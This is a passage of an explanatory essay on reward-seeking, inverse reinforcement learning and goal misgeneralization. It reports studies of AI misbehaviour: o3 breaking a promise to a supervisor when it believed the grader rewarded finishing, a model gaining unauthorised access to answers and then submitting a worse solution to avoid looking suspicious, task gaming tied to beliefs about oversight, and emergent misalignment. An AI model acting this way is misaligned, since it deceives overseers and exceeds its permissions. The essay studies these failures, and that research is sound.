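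The host also mentioned evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks are recent, so evolution has had no time to adapt people to them. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and adjust the network to do well in it.

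In his main reply, he returns to the series of video games. An agent that has to work out what success means in each new game must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. Whether or not we call that observation reward, the agent can interfere with it, and has a reason to if it is trying to raise the score. He makes the same point about a chatbot that has learned to pursue remarks like "perfect, that's great" from its user. The chatbot may never think about reward beyond those words, but it can still consider ways to make the microphone pick them up.

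Cohen also thinks part of the dispute is about words. When some people would say a chess program just wants to win, he would say it believes reward comes from winning, and he means the same thing. He prefers his wording because it shows that the result depends on an enormous inductive bias, which designers can then try to create or check for. He also doubts that any agent could collect far more reward than a person could, across many kinds of task, without trying to.

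This reply is convincing for agents that have to learn what to pursue from a signal they can observe while they work, but less so for a network that receives no score after training. Such a network could act on aims it acquired in training without reasoning about where they came from. Cohen expects agents like that to be less useful, and he regards goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an aim that matched the intended one only in training, as a failure to consider enough hypotheses. But an argument about which agents would be most capable does not settle what a given training method will produce, so Turner's objection leaves a question that only experiments can answer.

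### Evidence from language models

In a language model's training, a grader takes the place of the camera. The grader is usually an automated process that scores the model's outputs. Unlike the dogs, the model has learned about graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to think about them. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the task.

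Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow their developers or the grader by changing what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. A model that follows its developers should be more honest after training on the first set, and one that follows the grader should be more honest after training on the second.

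The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
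| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied between tests, and all the copies came from one training run.

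Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, moved much less after training to cheat. Redwood Research, which trained that version, had already judged that it had learned to cheat less strongly.

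These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to its grader. They don't show that o3 wanted approval for its own sake, because a model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. They also don't demonstrate Cohen's proximal model. The late copy of o3 did what it believed the grader would reward, but it did not interfere with the grader. The researchers also supplied its new beliefs, whereas Cohen's agent would find out for itself that it could cover the lens.

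Some models have gone further towards controlling what a grader sees. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

*Why do models task game*, a 2026 investigation of models that exploit gaps in the tasks they are given, also found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. A fixed habit of taking shortcuts would not vary in this way. But the investigation also found models that kept improving a piece of code after being told the matter was closed. If they expected no further score, this looks more like attachment to the task than pursuit of the signal.

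A model's aims may also depend on whether it thinks it is being graded. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that unconditional reward-seeking does not explain how models behave in everyday use, because a model that always sought reward would be noticeably less trustworthy. One commenter replied that evidence from a growing number of models contradicts the post's scepticism about reward-seeking. The two sides may partly be describing different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as behaviour on a particular range of inputs, and suggest it could be common in tasks that resemble a model's training and rare in ordinary conversation.

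Training a model out of pursuing the grader's approval is hard. The usual remedy for a wrong aim is to add examples on which pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the right one. But a model that pursues approval and correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns at least as much on every example as one that pursues the task. If the developers notice a difference between the task and what the grader rewards, and correct the grader, the model can pursue the corrected grader's approval. Training can penalise the model for wrong predictions about the grader, but this teaches it to predict the grader better.

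## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A woman walks to bay 7 of a garage one morning. A truck towed her car to a pound during the night, but she doesn't know that yet. The garage has a robot whose job is to help her, and it does know. She may want to stand in bay 7, or she may want her car and wrongly believe that it is there. She would walk to bay 7 in either case, so her walk fits both explanations equally well.

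The robot should keep the bay clear if she wants to stand in it, but give her the address of the pound if she wants her car. A human attendant would give her the address at once, since people often want their cars and hardly ever want to stand in empty parking bays. He knew that before he saw her, so he did not learn it from her walk.

Unlike the agent with the camera, which could see its own reward and was unsure only where it came from, the robot never sees the woman's reward. To infer it by inverse reinforcement learning, the robot has to assume something about how her wants lead to her actions. The planner is the assumed rule that turns her reward into actions, and it includes any mistakes, habits and false beliefs that affect what she does.

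### Strong preferences and careful choices

The most common planner is a person who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. For two options, the chance that she picks the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta R}}$$

Here Δ*R* is how much more reward she gets from the first option than from the second, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0, she is equally likely to pick either option. If β is large, she almost always picks the better one. If β is negative, she tends to pick the worse one.

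Suppose that the woman can drive to work or take the bus, and that over many mornings she drives 88% of the time. All of the following fit:

| β | Δ*R* (driving minus bus) | Chance that she drives | What she is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | She slightly prefers driving and chooses carefully |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | She prefers driving more strongly and chooses less carefully |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | She prefers the bus and usually makes the wrong choice |

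The formula contains only the product of β and Δ*R*, which is 2 in every row, so no record of her mornings can distinguish between the rows. Adding a taxi as a third option doesn't help, because the odds between any two options still depend only on β times the difference in reward.

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless, because doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change which plan is best for her. But it matters when the robot has to choose between people. Two drivers who each pick their cars 88% of the time may care about them very differently, so if the robot can fetch only one car before nine, it can't work out from their choices whose to fetch.

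The third row is more serious, because a robot that acted on it would hide the woman's car keys to help her. Researchers normally exclude it by requiring β to be positive, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) does. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a popular method that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of short recordings, using the same formula with β in effect set to 1. These assumptions are sensible, but researchers could not have inferred them from any record of choices.

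### Pairs of planner and reward

The problem grows if the planner can be anything at all. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who already knows a person's entire policy, meaning what she does in every situation. This observer can predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It still has to split the policy into a planner *p* and a reward *R* such that

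$$p(R) = \pi$$

where π is the policy. Any reward whatever can form half of such a pair, because the planner may be one that ignores the reward and outputs the policy regardless.

A helper that doesn't know the reward can have high regret, which is the difference between the reward it could have achieved for the person and the reward it did achieve. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward on which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the robot has two actions, one worth 1 to the woman and the other worth −1, and can't tell which is which. If it picks the wrong one, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1 on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

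An observer might hope that a simplicity prior would pick out a sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three pairs that always fit and are no use to a helper, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | As an account of the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and does all this anyway |
| Perfectly rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
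| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

They then show that these pairs are almost as short as any pair that fits. Suppose the shortest one takes 1,000,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward produces the woman's policy. A description of the perfectly rational pair can therefore consist of those 1,000,000 bits followed by an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever action comes out, and to have the planner take the action with the highest reward. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. Similar instructions produce the other two pairs. (How short the instructions are depends on the language, as with the emeralds, so the result covers only languages that can express such operations briefly.)

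The same method can reverse the reward in any pair of planner and reward. Changing the sign of the reward, and having the planner change it back before using it, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description only slightly longer. A pair with a person's real reward therefore has nearly the same description length as a pair with its exact negative.

If the two reversals take ten bits, the simplicity prior still makes one version 1,024 times as likely as the other, but which one depends on the language. Engineers often write programs that minimize a cost, and these are no longer than programs that maximize a reward. If the shortest description of the woman used costs, an observer who read them as rewards would get everything she wants backwards.

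### Is the sensible pair any longer?

The sensible pair must also be longer for a simplicity prior to settle on a degenerate pair. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is, but they state this as a conjecture.

They mainly argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and each kind of good, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. In a 1974 study, some participants changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument. A particular split of a person's policy therefore contains information about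 whoever made the split as well as about that person. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

One objection is that a sensible pair might be very complicated and still be the shortest that fits, since any accurate description of human behaviour will be long. If the shortest way to generate the woman's policy is to describe what she wants and how she pursues it, then the sensible pair is the one that takes 1,000,000 bits. The degenerate pairs have to contain it to reproduce her behaviour, much as the model of a car that exists only when observed had to contain the ordinary model. This makes them up to 100 bits longer, so the prior favours the sensible pair. But the proof is also compatible with the sensible pair taking 1,050,000 bits, in which case the odds against it are astronomical.

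The argument may also prove too much, since the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless for finding laws of physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with starting conditions. A degenerate alternative has no real laws, and its starting conditions list everything that ever happens. We could generate that list by running the true laws, so the alternative is only slightly longer than the shortest account.

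A defender of the conjecture can answer that physicists use their laws mainly to predict, and that the observer here can already predict everything the woman will do. Yet it still doesn't know what she wants. (Physicists do also need to separate laws from starting conditions to say what would have happened if things had begun differently, so the two cases are closer than this answer suggests.)

A better answer depends on what each pair implies about her mistakes. A sensible pair determines, for every situation, how far her action falls short of what would have served her best, so it has to contain all the information about her mistakes as well as her behaviour. The degenerate pairs imply that she never makes a mistake, or that she always makes the worst one, so they need to contain only her behaviour. The sensible pair must therefore be longer, unless there is a simple way to compute her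 mistakes from her behaviour, and nobody has found one.

But if the shortest description of her behaviour already includes her wants and her planning, the information about her mistakes adds no length. The dispute therefore depends largely on a fact about brains: whether the shortest description of how a person acts divides into something she wants and a method of pursuing it. It may not divide that way. A man lights a cigarette every evening and says he wishes he could stop. A complete description of his brain would include both the craving and the wish, but it might not determine which of them a helper should serve and which it should treat as a fault in his planning.

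Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Forbidding particular pairs would not be enough. The observer could rule out all three degenerate pairs in a few bits, but a pair that makes the woman perfectly rational in everything except one choice of breakfast would be nearly as short and no more useful.

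### Rewards that fit when the planner is known

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by fixing the planner in advance. Skalse and Abate worked out which rewards are then still consistent with the behaviour. Their version of the slip-prone planner acts over many steps, and she is more likely to take an action the more reward she can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. They prove that two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when we can turn one into the other by two kinds of change.

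One kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same. Suppose the elevator comes half the time when the woman presses the button. Her average reward per press is 1 whether she gets 1 every time or 2 only when the elevator comes, so she will press the button equally often in both cases.

The other kind, called potential shaping, adds positive and negative rewards that always cancel out. Suppose a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it is one step away, 0.81 if it is two steps away, and so on. Now add to the woman's real reward −9 when she enters bay 7, 1 for each further step she stays there, and 10 when she leaves. If she leaves on the next step, the 10 counts for 9 and cancels the −9. If she stays forever, the rewards of 1 add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which is also 9. The added amounts come to zero however long she stays, so they never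 affect what she does, and we can't tell from her behaviour whether she gets them.

In the setting where the observer learned the reward, this ambiguity does no harm. All the rewards that fit put every possible plan in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one the robot uses. (An observer who assumes that she never slips learns less, because it finds out which actions are best but usually not how the others compare.)

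The ambiguity can do a lot of harm when the setting changes. In a building where the elevator comes nine times in ten, the first elevator reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. The rewards and penalty in bay 7 can do more harm. Suppose the robot has inferred the version of her reward that includes them, and it plans further ahead than she does, so that each step of delay reduces a reward by only 1%. The rewards for staying in the bay forever now add up to 99, or 90 after subtracting the penalty of 9 for entering. Unless something else is worth more, the robot will conclude that she should stand in bay 7 forever.

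Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, where they rank all plans alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Under a new discount rate, the rewards that fit any behaviour always include two that are 1 apart, or as close to 1 as we like. This holds however small the change, provided that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. The same is true of any change in how likely actions are to have their results. So a learner isn't guaranteed to avoid a bad reward, but the theorem doesn't mean that it will usually end up with one.

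### When the assumed planner is wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly, so it matters which errors about the planner are harmless. An error about β is harmless as long as β is positive. If the observer assumes that the woman is twice as reliable as she is, it will infer differences in reward half as large as the real ones, but the order of her plans stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that for the slip-prone planner, no other kind of error always preserves the whole order. If the observer only needs to find the best plan, the woman's real planner can be any that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. An observer that assumes perfect rationality does not have this tolerance for error.

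Errors about how the person thinks the world works are much worse. In the towed car example, the woman plans as if walking to bay 7 will get her to her car. An observer who assumes she plans with an accurate picture of the garage will conclude that she wants the bay. Skalse and Abate find no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one, even if the observer's account of her beliefs is very nearly right. They find no such guarantee for a slightly wrong discount rate either.

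Habits also mislead an observer that expects only random slips. Suppose the woman now parks in bay 12 but forgets this every morning and walks to bay 7 first. With β set to 1, the observer compares two reward functions, one that values bay 7 more by 2 and one that values bay 12 more by 2. Each walk to bay 7 has a probability of 88% under the first and 12% under the second. After five mornings, the observer puts the odds that she prefers bay 7 at about 22,000 to 1. It is misled because it assumes her mistakes are random and would average out, but she makes the same one every day.

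Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can also lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, a woman who very slightly prefers driving might drive on 50.1% of mornings, and one who very slightly prefers the bus might drive on 49.9%. Telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of mornings, yet their rewards are opposites. Skalse and Abate point out that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and that such people may be rare. Their measure of error also ignores how strongly someone cares, and a person who hardly cares whether she drives loses little if the robot guesses wrong.

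These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, in which a wrong planner could lead to large errors but a better one reduced them.

### A guarantee that no inductive bias can give

Skalse and Abate treat a learner's inductive bias as a rule that picks one reward from all those that fit the behaviour. They prove that the choice of rule does not affect whether the learner is certain to avoid the bad rewards. If two rewards fit the same behaviour but differ in a way that matters, the learner will give the same answer whichever is true, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

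A rule can do a little better if we count the size of the error. When two different rewards fit, the learner can at best halve its worst error, by picking a reward halfway between them if there is one.

This standard is demanding because it requires the robot to be right about every person it could meet. A robot that always assumes people want their cars will help almost everyone, but it has no guarantee because it will fail the rare visitor who really does want to stand in bay 7. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the result is no reason to avoid a bias that suits the people who use the garage.

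### What an evaluator believes she saw

If the robot knew that the woman believed her car was in bay 7, it could count her walk as evidence that she wants the car. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to people who rate an AI system's behavior. In a well-known case from 2017, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. If we know that an evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, we can treat her approval as approval of grasping.

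In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Her score for a video is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each to be present multiplied by how much she likes it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{features}} (\text{believed strength}) \times (\text{how much she likes it})$$

Suppose there are two features, being near the ball and grasping it. The evaluator watches the misleading video, believes that both are present and gives it a 5. From this rating we can infer only the sum of the values she places on the two features. She might value grasping at 4 and nearness at 1, or nearness at 5 and grasping at 0. Then she watches a video in which she can see that the hand is near the ball but not grasping it, and gives it a 1. Nearness must therefore be worth 1 to her and grasping 4. In the first video the hand was really only near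 the ball, so what it did was worth 1 to her, although she gave it a 5.

If the hand could never be near the ball without grasping it, the first score would have been enough, since only the sum would matter. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if we can build every combination of features that can really occur by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the evaluator has believed she saw.

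This calculation requires us to know what she believes, and we rarely do. Lang and Forré acknowledge that we don't even have a list of the features people use. They show that a less exact model will work if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could and still leaves no ambiguity. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models.

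An observer that also infers the woman's beliefs from her behaviour faces the same problem again. She could want to stand on the roof and believe that bay 7 is the roof. Unless something limits what she might believe, the observer can reconcile any action with any desire by choosing suitable beliefs, just as it could by choosing a suitable planner.

### Means and ends

An observer can misread even a person with accurate beliefs, because people do many things only for the sake of something later. A chess player protects her queen because it helps her win. An observer who concludes that keeping the queen is rewarding in itself has mistaken a means for an end.

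This mistake can be severe, even though the observer rewards things that the person values. Consider an invented story with the same structure as an example in Van Roy. A woman waits at home for a festival ticket, which takes 1,000 days on average. She then spends a day in a queue, with a reward of −1, and a day at the festival, with a reward of 1,000, before going home to wait again. Her average reward is about 1 per day. An observer notices that she is always pleased to have reached the queue, and assigns a reward of 50 to the queue and 1,000 to the festival. Under the observer's rewards, standing in the queue forever averages 50 per day, while going in and starting again averages about 1.05. A robot that uses these rewards to plan her life will keep her in the queue, where her actual reward is −1 per day, the worst possible average.

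The same thing happened in a 2017 experiment, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge and asked which they preferred. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the trained program climbed to the top and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to the choice model, which scores a clip only by the rewards within it. People prefer a clip that ends near the key because of what will come next, but the model can fit that preference only if the top of the ladder is rewarding in itself.

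He describes an alternative model, from his earlier work with Henrik Marklund, that adds to each clip's score the value of the position where it ends, meaning the reward that someone in that position can expect from then on. The model learns reward and value separately, so it can treat the top of the ladder as a good position on the way to the key without rewarding anyone for staying there.

This also explains why the payments in bay 7 were harmless in their original setting but the reward for queueing was not. In potential shaping, the amounts added for arriving, staying and leaving offset one another, so the total never depends on how long she stays. The observer's reward for queueing adds 50 every day with no offsetting deduction.

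### Watching several tasks

The robot in the garage could learn more by watching the woman in other situations. The table shows where she would go on three accounts of her:

| Situation | She wants to stand in bay 7 | She wants her car | She wants to avoid her car but always does the opposite of what would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the car is in bay 7 | Bay 7 | Bay 7 | Bay 7 |
| She sees the car in bay 12 | Bay 7 | Bay 12 | Bay 12 |
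| She learns that the car is at the pound | Bay 7 | The pound | The pound |

Either of the last two situations would show whether she wants the bay or the car, much as parking in bay 12 showed whether a car returns to bay 7 by itself.

Several tasks can also settle what a single task leaves open about the size of rewards. In the first building, the elevator came half the time, so the robot could learn only that the rewards for its coming and not coming average 1. Suppose the woman's choices in the second building, where it comes nine times in ten, show an average of 1.8. If *a* is the reward when it comes and *b* the reward when it doesn't, then

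$$0.5a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = 1.8$$

The only solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Skalse and Abate credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining several environments narrows the choice of reward in this way. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result that if a person is perfectly rational, watching her in a wide enough range of environments determines her reward except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is best for her.

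Watching her in more tasks can't help us choose between the last two columns of the table, because reversing the reward and the planner together leaves her behaviour the same in every task. It can't rule out the degenerate pairs either. We can treat the whole set of tasks as one large task by including the current task in her situation, and the earlier argument then applies to her policy for the large task.

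Even wanting the bay and wanting the car are easy to tell apart only because the table assumes what she believes. If someone tells her that the car is at the pound and she thinks he is joking, she will go to bay 7 to find it, just as she would if she wanted to stand there. The robot would then need to know whether she believed him, and it could not learn that from where she went.

Van Roy recommends that an agent keep learning about a person's reward while it acts and ask questions when a mistake could be serious. In the garage, the robot can tell the woman where her car is and see where she goes. This saves her a search if she wants the car and takes a few seconds of her time if she wants to stand in bay 7. It would harm her only if she wanted to avoid her car and always acted against her own interests. Nothing she does could be evidence against that explanation, so the robot has to start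 with a strong bias against it.

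## When training leaves two goals open: a coin game and language models

The robot in the garage could not tell from a woman's walk whether she wanted her car or the bay. Engineers can have the same problem with a neural network they trained themselves. If two goals would have earned the same reward on every training example, the network's success in training fits both. The engineers may not find out which goal it pursues until it faces a situation where the two call for different actions.

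*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the level ended when the player reached the coin. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with only the screen image as input, and became good at reaching the coin.

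The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "move right" had fitted the training levels equally well, and the network had learned to move right.

A player that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the network got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. If so, the network could get the coin in almost 60% of levels without pursuing it.

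### Skill without the intended goal

Langosco and his co-authors call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, since an incapable network can only cause accidents. The designers' reward was correct, since they wanted the network to get the coin and rewarded it for nothing else. By that measure, the network did badly in the new levels.

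Before we can say that a network pursues the wrong goal, we need some reason to think that it pursues a goal at all. The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the game. On one, the path comes from an agent with some reward *R*. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal behind them. The probability of the path on the first explanation is an average over possible rewards:

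$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R) \times \text{prior}(R)$$

The second probability is a similar average over devices. If the first probability is higher but the path earns little of the intended reward, the path counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they built to resemble each kind of failure. Paths that headed straight for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For paths that wandered at random unless they hit a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The sums are too large to compute for a complicated game, and they require a prior over rewards, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

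### Right, wall or coin

More than one wrong goal could explain why the player ran past the coin. The network might have learned to move right or to go to the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the player could pass through. The player reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The network had two outputs: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The training procedure uses the critic's predictions to adjust the actor. The critic's prediction was highest when the player was touching the wall and had not yet gone through it, and whether the picture contained a coin made no discernible difference. So the actor ended up favouring the right and the critic the wall, even though they shared the part of the network that processes the picture and learned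 from the same levels.

Most people choose shape over colour in the block example that opened the discussion of inductive bias, but another of these networks chose colour. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked its way.

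Training can also produce a wrong goal that doesn't fit the training data perfectly. In a game with keys and chests, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so a player that simply collected keys did well. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Like the observer who thought that the festival-goer liked queueing, it had treated a means as an end. Langosco and his co-authors suggest that one reason may be that picking up keys is easier to learn, because it happens more often than opening chests.

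### Moving the coin in a few levels

More levels of the original kind could not have separated the coin from the right-hand end. But when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it in the test, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further.

The difference in reward behind this change was small, but it was enough to influence a choice between goals that would otherwise have earned equal reward. If a player that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in about 55% of the changed levels, as the baseline agent did in the later experiment, it misses the coin in the other 45%. Only 2% of levels were changed, so it misses the coin in about 0.9% of all levels, and learning to get the coin raises its training reward by less than 1%.

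Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level. The trained network then got coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. In a maze game, however, Langosco's team needed much more variety. They had trained a network to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the network still relied on location, even though location was now a less accurate guide than the cheese itself. The network stopped doing this only when the region was quite large.

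### Cues that are easy to extract

Researchers who work with language models have tried to predict how much evidence a network needs before it stops using the wrong rule. These models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text, usually by predicting words. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues examined versions of BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer followed the judge", because both contain the same words. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with such overlap really did follow, so relying on overlap usually gave the right answer. Yet other researchers had been able to extract who did what to whom from BERT's internal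 representations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT used the overlap rule even though it contained the information needed for a better one.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that such a model favours whichever feature is easier to extract from what it learned in pretraining. They measured how hard a feature is to extract by the total number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the sentences which ones have the feature. To do this, we would send the labels in blocks, train a classifier on the blocks already sent, and use its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. Each label takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to that label. This is the same measure we used earlier to compare learners.

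If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon gives the right labels a probability of 99%, and each further label takes about 0.014 bits to encode. If the probability stays at 50%, each label takes a full bit. The classifier starts from the pretrained model, so the number of bits depends on how that model represents sentences. Pretraining in effect determines which rules count as simple, as Iris's upbringing did for her.

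The first experiment used a small network with no pretraining, which had to label sequences of ten numbers. One feature, the target, always determined the correct label. A second feature, the presence of the number 2, went along with the target in the original training data, but the researchers could add sequences that contained a 2 without the target. Detecting a 2 cost about 400 bits. The four targets varied a great deal:

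| Target feature | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 290 |
| It begins with the same number twice | 175,740 |
| It has the same number twice in a row somewhere | 242,200 |
| Its first and last numbers are the same | 397,640 |

There were 200,000 labels, so the total loss on the last two targets was higher than guessing would have given. The classifiers overfitted the early blocks and then made confident mistakes.

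When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once one training sequence in a thousand contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the 2 even if a large share of the training sequences contradicted that cue. It could learn any of the four targets when trained on that target alone, so the easier cue was keeping it from using the harder one.

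The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. One target feature was whether a word such as "ever" appears where the grammar allows it, and the competing cue was whether the sentence contains a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the negation and so separates the two. Across 20 pairs of features, the researchers recorded the smallest share of separating sentences a model needed in its training data to get almost everything right. The easier the target was to extract relative to the cue, the smaller the share. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google model, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models could learn it even from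 data with no separating sentences.

Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown that extractability causes the choice. To show this, someone would have to make a feature easier to extract and see whether the model then relied on it more.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

By then, developers had begun to fine-tune language models with reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same pattern held in these models. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, was given the openings of film reviews to continue. It earned reward for writing something positive if the opening contained the target feature, and for writing something negative if it didn't. A second language model scored how positive the text was.

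In one task, the target cue was a rating above 6/10 at the start of the prompt, and the competing cue was the word "review" after the rating. The original training prompts had both cues or neither. A prompt beginning "4/10 review" separates them, because a model that relies on the word "review" will write praise and lose reward.

When training included no separating prompts, the model's average reward on separating test prompts was higher if the target was relatively easy to extract. The model needed no separating prompts for the easiest targets, about 1% for a task called "film vs movie", 5% for the ratings and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

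These figures concern prompts that had only the misleading cue. Prompts that had only the target never appeared in training, and the results on them were mixed. The model learned to respond to high ratings by themselves, but for most of the harder targets, it stopped relying on the wrong cue without reliably learning the right one. In the space-counting task, a lot of evidence against the wrong cue even made the model do worse when both cues were present. It may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

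The experiment tested one pair of cues at a time, and the researchers left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither cue. They got similar results with a larger version of GPT-2, but even that model is tiny by today's standards.

### Steering newer models

Since 2025, researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning can change a large language model's behaviour far outside the task it was trained on. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The training data fitted both a narrow rule, to write flawed code, and a broad one, to act against people's interests. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The same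 code then fitted a harmless broad rule, to help with what the user asked for.

Developers can use this sensitivity to the prompt to steer what a model learns. Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, then tested it on ordinary requests. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it for the test, the model used capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training changed the model's general habits less. The method, known as inoculation prompting, also reduced emergent misalignment.

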